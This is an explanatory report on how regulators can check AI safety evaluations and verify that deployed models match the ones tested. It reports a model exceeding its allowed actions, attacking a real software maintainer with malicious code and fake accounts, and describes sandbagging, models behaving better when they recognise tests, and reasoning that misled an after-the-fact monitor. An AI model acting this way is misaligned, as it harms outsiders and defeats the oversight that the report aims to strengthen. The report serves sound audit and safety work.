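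Developers already rely on AI to read AI output. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said staff now had little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first had written. If regulators do the same, they will need people who regularly read some of the evidence themselves, including evidence the AI has passed. As in Gujarat's back-checks, specialists could repeat a random sample of the AI's assessments without seeing its verdicts.

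Few national authorities could afford to maintain their own test cases, but the EU's AI Office could keep one set for all of them. A market surveillance officer without AI training would then only need to look up whether a tool had passed and when. The AI Office would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them often, or vendors would train their tools to recognise them.

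## AI models that behave differently when tested

An inspector who sees only a clean score on a safety test cannot tell whether the model is safe. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or its developer may have given the auditor false answers.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer may then be as badly misled as the inspector, and so has a reason to help find the problem. But a developer that falsifies answers will try to hide it, so the inspector needs evidence that the developer cannot easily alter.

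### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from the tendency to use it, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It may follow the rules because it is being tested, or break them because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation can hurt anyone. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately underperform, and an official could then take the low score as proof that the model cannot do the task.

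Li and colleagues give a model a transcript, the record of a conversation or task, and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The model answers up to five differently worded questions about each transcript. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

The detection score, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious of everything, but if this raises all the scores equally, the detection score stays the same because it depends only on their order.

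The 12 models in the study had detection scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found detection scores of up to 0.83 among nine earlier models, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model worked as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

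Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some of the group's tests. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report Anthropic published with the model) shows stated awareness of being tested rising from 20% to 80% during training.

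Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing that down. Asking the model directly gives something closer to a maximum, since a model that cannot spot a test when prompted is unlikely to do so unprompted. But the second estimate assumes the model answers honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested.

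Small differences between models may come from the measurement method. Questions that work well on one model can lower another's detection score by up to 0.08. Which model produced a real-use transcript also explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Every model in that comparison rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models.

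### The British test that newer models passed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

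AISI then investigated whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a tempting route through someone outside the exercise. The researchers ran eight models through each exercise two to five times, with no connection to the real internet.

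| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
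| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An inspector would give both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 a clean pass. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on an outsider. Finding no attacks in its 300 runs does not rule out a true rate of about 1%, or somewhat more because the runs repeated the same 100 exercises.

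The models also differed in how often they recognised the purpose of the exercise. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the exercise might be an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers described an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models mentioned a possible alignment test much more often while they worked, and they attacked far less.

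An inspector cannot assume that a model will score better when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, yet it attacked in 32%. It might have been more careful on the real internet, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously because Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as simulated.

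Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. In simulated replays of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, such as a statement that the maintainer was outside the exercise. With enough of them, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. An inspector who had only questioned the model would probably have passed it, but even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

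### Better training or better recognition

Anthropic's newer models may have improved because Anthropic trained them to respect limits, or because they got better at noticing when someone is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

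The models' reasoning gives some support to both explanations. The newer Claude models usually gave an attack being out of scope or harmful as their reason for holding back. Good training should produce that reasoning, but a model that knew it was being tested might write the same thing. After reading transcripts from the replays by hand, the researchers concluded that recognizing the test might explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement. Models generally did not attack when they mentioned an alignment test in their reasoning.

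Evaluators could first separate the runs in which a model mentioned a test from those in which it did not. Suppose Opus 5.5 did not mention a test in 100 of its 300 runs. If recognizing the test explained the whole improvement, those 100 runs should look like Mythos 5's, with about 60 attacks. There were none, so training would have to explain much of the difference. The weakness of this comparison is that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, which Mythos 5's figures of 2% and 45% suggest may be common.

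Evaluators could get better evidence by making the exercises harder to tell from real work. If the attacks then returned, the earlier clean score would have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. If they stayed rare, better training would be the more likely explanation. Records of real use would also help, if the model had similar opportunities to misbehave.

An official who reads only a summary may not learn that it is still unclear how often models recognize that they are being tested. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 repeats the August risk report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. That report also has a section headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", but it appears among the limitations, more than 60 pages in.

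### Detecting a developer's false answers

If a developer changes a model's answers before the auditor sees them, it doesn't matter whether the model can detect that it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor would need to see to catch such changes. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on its own set of artificial data. Each classifier takes five numbers and answers yes or no, as a lender's software might approve or reject an applicant.

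For every question, the researchers prepared an honest response and a false one. The false response was the model's real response to a different question, which was as similar as possible to the original but produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A second program, acting as the auditor, received the original question and one of the responses and had to decide whether the response belonged to that question. The researchers trained this program on about 1,050 classifiers and tested it on about 240 others with new questions.

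The researchers varied three resources. The auditor could ask each model between one and 1,400 questions, and its detection program could have from 500 to 100,000 adjustable values, a measure of computing power. The third resource was access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answer. Higher levels added the raw score behind that answer, then the outputs of the model's hidden layers (the intermediate steps in its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the answer.

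The paper gives the starting score and the average gain from each further level of access. Adding them up gives the approximate detection scores in the last column.

| What the auditor sees | Average gain | Approximate detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
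| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, no matter how many questions it asked or how large its program was. A yes or no doesn't show which question produced it, so the auditor would have to know the model well enough to predict the right answer. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the question and keeps details that later layers discard.

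Asking more questions helped when the auditor could see inside the model, but the benefit levelled off at about 100 questions per model. Extra computing power rarely helped, except for the smallest programs. The scores in the table are averages over all these settings, so an auditor with plenty of questions would score above 0.69.

Even a score of 0.69 for single answers could be useful if a developer falsified many of them. If the detector's readings for honest and false answers follow normal distributions of equal width, and its errors are independent, averaging the readings over 20 false answers would raise the detection score from 0.69 to about 0.99. Averaging would not improve a score of 0.50. A developer that falsified only the few most damaging answers would be much harder to catch.

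### Why a fairness audit needs less access

Goyal and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on two other tasks. In one, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average answers for two groups of people. In the other, the auditor looked for lies in the replies of four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of more access |
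|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's program is fairly large | Cuts it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting false answers | Helps up to about 100 questions per model | Raises the detection score by about 0.19 in total |
| Detecting lies | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

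A fairness gap depends only on a model's answers, so an auditor mostly needs enough of them to measure it. New York's impact ratios also depend only on answers, and an auditor with many records could calculate them without seeing inside the software, provided the records are genuine. If a company refuses to open its model and offers more data instead, a regulator could reasonably accept that for a fairness audit, but not for a check on whether the answers are genuine.

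Lie detection falls between the two. The auditor's detection score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

Those scores apply to the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the scores for two of the models were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the detector had learned features specific to the original lies.

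The experiment on false answers has larger gaps. Its classifiers are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and they learned from artificial data. The auditor also trained on thousands of labelled examples of honest and false answers, which no regulator would have for a company's real product. The auditor's performance also depended on how the researchers falsified the answers. When they chose substitute questions less carefully, the raw score alone was enough to detect false answers almost perfectly.

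The false responses also included the model's real internal results for the substitute question. A dishonest company could try to invent those results too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but they did not test it. A bare yes or no can't show whether the answer is real. This finding probably carries over best to models of other sizes, because it depends on how little information the answer contains and not on the size of the model.

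### Hidden and renewed test questions

Keeping test questions secret is the easiest remedy for a non-expert to use. A developer cannot train a model on secret questions or prepare false answers to them. An agency could commission 400 questions, publish 200 chosen at random, and keep the rest sealed until the test. The inspector would then compare the model's percentage scores on the published and sealed questions.

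Suppose that a model answers 96% of the published questions acceptably but only 81% of the sealed ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.96 × 0.04/200 + 0.81 × 0.19/200) ≈ 0.031,

so the gap of 15 percentage points is almost five standard errors wide, far too large to blame on luck. The agency drew lots, so the sealed questions should be no harder on average. The most likely explanation is that the developer prepared for the published ones.

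However, a new question can still look like a test question. A model that recognises tests in general would therefore behave equally well on both halves, and the inspector would see no gap. The questions also stop being secret once they reach a model on the company's own computers, because the company can record them. A company that reads them as they arrive could falsify the answers.

The agency would therefore need a new set of questions each time, which is expensive and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones, much as Draeger's secrecy hid faults in its breathalyzer. Publishing each set after use would let companies challenge unfair questions without revealing those on the next test.

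### Tests that resemble ordinary use

A model can't adjust its behaviour to a test it doesn't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models worked as coding assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. None of the four models tested could reliably tell transcripts from this test apart from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. This is more reassuring than finding no sabotage in a test the models could easily recognise. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could still tell test scenarios from real ones when prompted, so recognition may have contributed to the result.

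Building such tests takes specialists, but an inspector could ask for the detection score alongside every safety result, and Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both. A clean result from a test with a detection score near 0.50 deserves more weight than one from a test at 0.90. The evaluator would have to remeasure the score for every new model, because newer models tend to be better at recognising tests.

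AISI acknowledges that even its realistic tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The July exercise gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, as was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, and the model targeted real people. AISI has since stopped giving models this access by default.

Evaluators could also build tests from records of real conversations, replacing the last few replies with new ones from the model under test. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. A company's own records would be the best source, but they contain customers' private information.

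### Observation after release

Watching a model in real use avoids having to make a test look like real use. It can also expose a developer that falsified its test answers, because customers see what the model actually does. An inspector could ask how many sessions the company reviewed, how it chose them and how many showed a breach, then compare the breach rate with the test result.

Reading a random sample of sessions can easily miss rare problems. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random sessions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Companies therefore use other AI models to read far more sessions than people could. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

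Anthropic had incidents similar to AISI's, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of them. The monitor relied on the model's reasoning, which had presented its actions as acceptable. An inspector should therefore ask whether the reviewers checked the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

Observing a model in real use also comes too late to prevent the first harm, and the company holds the records. Even in real use, a model may not believe its actions are real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which 0.76% of the company's internal traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.

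### Examination of the model's internals

Specialists can look for evaluation awareness inside a model even when its written reasoning never mentions a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues showed in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) that a simple statistical tool could detect this awareness from the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Other researchers have found that strengthening or weakening such signals changed how the model behaved on safety tests.

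An agency could commission a test that is run twice, first on the unmodified model and then with the model's internal signal for "this is a test" weakened. If the model misbehaves in none of 300 ordinary runs but in 45 of 300 with the signal weakened, a non-expert can see that it may have behaved well in the ordinary runs because it recognized that it was being tested.

The change might instead have damaged the model and made it behave erratically. To check, the specialists should disturb an unrelated part of its internal activity just as strongly and repeat the test. If the model also misbehaves in about 45 of those runs, the original result is little evidence that it was aware of being tested. If it misbehaves in only one or two, awareness becomes a much better explanation.

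It would be encouraging if neither version misbehaved, but the specialists may have failed to suppress the right signal. Tools that read a model's internals can also fail outside the conditions they were built for, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did.

This work requires deep access, which companies resist because it could expose trade secrets. Specialists who run the model on the agency's computers can record its answers themselves, so they don't have to trust the company's report of them. They would still have to verify that the company supplied the same model its customers use.

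## Checking that the tested software is the software in use

A safety test is useful to customers only if the company sells them the same model that it submitted for testing. Casino regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. Their inspectors compare two short codes to decide whether a slot machine's program is the one a laboratory approved, so they don't need to be able to read the program.

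### Slot machine inspections

The codes are hashes, which casino regulators usually call signatures. A typical check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer sends a game program to an independent laboratory, which tests it against the regulator's technical standards.
2. If the program passes, the laboratory calculates its hash and the regulator adds it to a list of approved software.
3. On the casino floor, the inspector connects a device to the machine, which produces the hash of the installed program.
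4. If the two codes match, the machine can go into play. If they differ, it stays out of play until someone explains why.

GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a testing laboratory's own account, says a match shows that the installed software is the software GLI certified. It also admits that checking many machines this way can be slow. Missouri has tried to speed up these checks by requiring newer machines to have a port for the inspector's device, so that nobody has to remove the circuit board (Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* (2024)).

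Some regulators supply the software for the comparison. Users of Washington State's tool drag a file into a window to get its hash and can then compare the file with approved ones (Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*). Nevada gives casinos a similar program that looks up whether the state has approved a game (Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier*).

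The hash is only one part of the inspection. Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Slot Machine Activity Manual* (2024), a changed hash counts as a modification, and the casino must normally request approval for it five business days in advance. State agents inspect and seal each new machine, and every month the casino submits a list of its machines with their serial numbers, locations and approved software. An inspector can therefore notice a missing machine as well as an altered one.

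A rigged machine could store the approved code and display it whenever an inspector asked. A Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission (2025) rule makes this harder. The state's central computer system checks each machine's software when the machine joins it. If the system relies on stored codes, it must have at least five for each game, each calculated from a different random starting value, and replace them daily. The machine has to combine the starting value with its software to get the right code, so an old code won't work. But a rigged machine could still calculate the right code from an intact copy of the approved program kept in spare memory.

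### How a hash detects a change

Suppose a program consists of the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4. They add up to 22, but a cheat could change the middle two to 3 and 8 without changing the total. A better method multiplies the running total by 31 before adding each number and keeps only the last three digits.

| | Original: 7, 2, 9, 4 | Altered: 7, 3, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 7 | 7 |
| Second number | 7 × 31 + 2 = 219 | 7 × 31 + 3 = 220 |
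| Third number | 219 × 31 + 9 = 6,798, keep 798 | 220 × 31 + 8 = 6,828, keep 828 |
| Fourth number | 798 × 31 + 4 = 24,742, keep **742** | 828 × 31 + 4 = 25,672, keep **672** |

A three-digit code has only 1,000 possible values, so a cheat could keep trying changes until one gave 742. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the SHA-256 code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

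Some methods in use are weaker. Training slides from NIGC (2017), the US regulator of tribal casinos, list simple checksums alongside modern hashes. Checksums detect accidental damage, but a cheat can easily get around them. GLI's paper mentions SHA-1, an older hash. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code. A dishonest manufacturer could prepare such a pair, send the harmless file to the laboratory and install the other in casinos.

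### Ron Harris and the inspectors' laptops

In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an employee of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines by secretly writing a program for the laptops that agents used to check them, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the laptop installed the cheating program. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet a particular sequence of coins.

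Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating in August 1996 (Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*) and later received a seven-year sentence. A prosecutor put the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, a figure based on the tax returns of Harris and three companions, but said nobody knew the true total.

The laptop detail comes from the newspaper's report of the sentencing. The state's list of people banned from casinos (Nevada Gaming Control Board's *GCB Excluded Person List*) includes Harris but does not describe his method, and the investigation file was still sealed in 1999. But the board had sent prosecutors a detailed explanation of the scheme in October 1995, and the court accepted his guilty plea, so there is little reason to doubt the main facts.

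Routine checks did not expose Harris. He had also worked out how to predict the results of some electronic keno games, and police arrested him in January 1995 after his partner tried to collect $100,000 from an Atlantic City casino. Rex Carlson, who ran the board's laboratory, says that he discovered the slot machine scheme and that his staff supplied the expertise to solve it (Las Vegas Sun's *Ex Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999)).

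Following the procedure more carefully would not have helped an inspector notice this kind of tampering, because the procedure installed the program. A device that can read a machine's memory but not write to it would have prevented the installation. A second device, with software written by different people, could have revealed altered software. Kansas now requires both the state lottery and the gaming commission's security staff to approve the program that generates its stored codes, so a single employee cannot easily change it.

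### AI models that differ from the advertised version

In April 2025 Meta released the AI model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But the model in second place was an experimental version that Meta had adjusted for conversation and that the public could not download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

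Other companies run models such as Llama on their own computers and sell access to customers, who see only the models' answers. These companies can save money by compressing the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely, or by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 such services with answers from Meta's published weights. The pattern of answers differed at 11 of the 31. This does not prove fraud, since a provider might have compressed the model or added a watermark without thinking that customers would mind.

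Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer does not. They found 17 resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model. For example, two resellers' GPT-5 looked like a small open model called GLM-4-9B. One reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, which may be a test error, since that substitution would be unlikely to save the reseller money.

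Safety results from a reseller's service may be misleading. On one set of harmful requests, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness under a particular attack, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. An inspector who relied on the resellers' results would have underestimated the danger of Google's model.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Asking a model for its name is the simplest test, but a provider can add a hidden instruction telling it to give a different one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also trained programs to recognise a model by its writing style. These programs were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when distinguishing a model from a compressed copy of itself.

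Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting, which sends a service chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. They also used Gao and colleagues' equality test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. To measure the error rates, they built three services that used the advertised model and three that always used a substitute.

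*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, in which the provider substitutes only some answers. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer is according to that model's own probabilities:

*score* = (*surprise of the answer* − *expected surprise*) / *standard deviation*

Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. These settings shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails the check if there are more of these answers than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

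| Test | Substitution | Detected | Honest services wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Every answer | 95% | 3% |
| Equality test, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Every answer | 81% | 5% |
| *API-TAIL*, with 200 requests | One answer in ten | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% at any of 26 services |

An *API-TAIL* check costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. But in one of the 16 settings, the substitute was an older version of the advertised model, and the check never detected it, even with 400 requests. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outside auditor could not use it on a closed model such as Claude.

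A service can pass one of these tests and still perform badly. Fingerprinting correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet their versions got only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's. A provider could also detect well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests.

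Fingerprinting has lower error rates, but if few services cheated, many of its fails would still be wrong. If five of 100 services used substitutes, it would correctly fail about five and wrongly fail about three.

### Comparing the hash of a model's weights

The most direct equivalent of a slot machine check would be to hash the model's weights. The evaluator calculates the hash during the safety test, and the agency publishes it. Later, an inspector visits the company's data centre and runs the agency's program, which shows whether the weights in use match the published hash. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing it would take less than two and a half minutes.

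The hash has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the company's standing instructions to the model, its safety filters and any documents the model searches. Otherwise the company could remove a filter after the test and still get a match.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Compressing a model or fixing a security flaw changes the hash completely, and AI companies make such changes far more often than casinos change their games. A five-day wait like the one in Massachusetts could delay urgent repairs. An agency could instead let the company register an emergency change immediately and repeat the relevant tests afterwards.

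The larger difficulty is that the company controls the computer. It could show the inspector the approved file while its customers use another, or alter the computer to always display the expected code. An inspector with a trustworthy hashing program still needs evidence that the computer is running that program on the right file.

### Attestation from sealed hardware

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The hardware can use a private key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of which software it has loaded there. Such keys can also identify a physical chip.

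Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety audit around this hardware:

1. The regulator and the auditor agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The sealed area starts from publicly available software, and the hardware signs a statement of what it loaded. The company and the auditor both check the statement before sending anything.
3. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
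4. The sealed area runs the test and calculates the hashes of the model and the test. The hardware signs a statement that links these hashes to the result, and a public log records it.
5. When the company later offers the model to customers, it loads the model into another sealed area, which refuses to run if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

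An inspector could pose as a customer, ask a question and have a program compare the statement with the log. The inspector would see whether they match, and the company's weights and the auditor's questions would stay secret.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's hardware with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which they compressed to fit. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches the cost on an ordinary processor without the sealed area. A million-token test would take more than six days on the prototype, compared with less than an hour and a half on the graphics chip.

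Most of that slowdown came from running the model on an ordinary processor. Nvidia's newer AI chips can form part of the sealed area. Cai and colleagues, who also used a model with 8 billion parameters, found that including an H100 in the sealed area reduced its output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on a single H100 and found noticeable delays. It advises operators to measure each model separately, because the slowdown does not follow a fixed rule.

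Large models need many chips working together. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of support for this the technology's central limitation. But in August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between several of Nvidia's newer chips and attests to the whole arrangement. Companies have also begun to offer sealed services. Microsoft publishes a policy stating which model, supporting software and instructions its service may run, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

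The inspector has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which may have business ties to the company under audit. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust. But then a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could expose the model or the questions.

A company that owns the server can also attack the hardware physically. In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with one of these keys could sign false statements. A company could also run the tested software on one sealed server for inspections and send its customers to ordinary servers. Inspectors can catch this only if they ask questions anonymously and ordinary customers' answers also come with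 signed statements.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right half the time by luck, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which one is red.

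With an AI model, the company proves that it calculated an answer correctly from secret weights:

1. After the safety test, the company publishes a hash of the approved weights.
2. The inspector sends a question, and the company returns an answer and a proof.
3. The inspector's program checks the proof against the hash, the question and the answer, and displays a match or no match.

If *x* is the question, *w* the weights and *y* the answer, the proof shows that the company knows a *w* with the published hash for which

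*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the model's calculation, written as a long series of additions and multiplications. The inspector does not have to trust the company or a chipmaker, but does have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for managing such audits, which was tested on a desktop computer. Its main example is a bank that has to prove that its credit scores come from an approved model. The last row of the table gives a result from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for a much larger model.

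| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof |
|---|---|---|
| Income predictor | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| Credit risk model | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Five image classifiers | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds |

For the two smallest models, making a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proofs for the image classifiers all took about the same time to make because the software padded each calculation to the same length. Checking a proof is much faster, at well under a second for the two smallest models and 2.4 seconds for Llama 2, so the company does most of the computing.

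Researchers are trying to make proofs practical for larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a design that supports a model with 671 billion parameters and keeps proof size and checking time constant, though the company still has to do the work of generating the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a lighter method that takes milliseconds, but it checks only selected paths through the model and reveals the weights along them.

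A company could also prove only a random sample of its answers. When Scaramuzza and colleagues' system proved one answer in 1,000, the average proving time for the smallest model fell to about 1.5 milliseconds per answer. As with the servers, a small random sample would probably expose large-scale substitution. The company must record each answer before it learns which ones it has to prove. Otherwise, it could use the approved model only for those.

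Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a company could make valid proofs with the approved model during an audit and use a different one for customers. They call this the deployment integrity gap, and suggest attestation of the live service or a tamper-evident record of every question and answer. Their proofs apply to a slightly rounded version of the model, so an auditor also has to check that the rounding does not affect the result.

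### Red and green lights for nuclear warheads

Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal how to build one. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed methods for checking weapons material without revealing secrets.

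One design measures the radiation from the container and calculates whether it holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The inspector sees only a green light for yes or a red light for no. The rest of the equipment, called an information barrier, hides the measurements.

The owner and the inspector both have to trust the device. The owner worries that it might record secrets, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. If either of them supplies it, the other has reason to object. The owner will not let the inspector take the device away for examination after it has measured a warhead.

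One precaution is to design the device jointly, as Britain and Norway tried to do. Another is to build many identical copies and let the inspector choose some to take apart. If the owner had rigged five of ten copies, an inspector who dismantled five at random would have only a 1 in 252 chance of picking none of the rigged ones. But even an expert may not notice a change inside a modern chip. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, partly because it is simple enough to examine and its makers had no reason to rig it for inspections.

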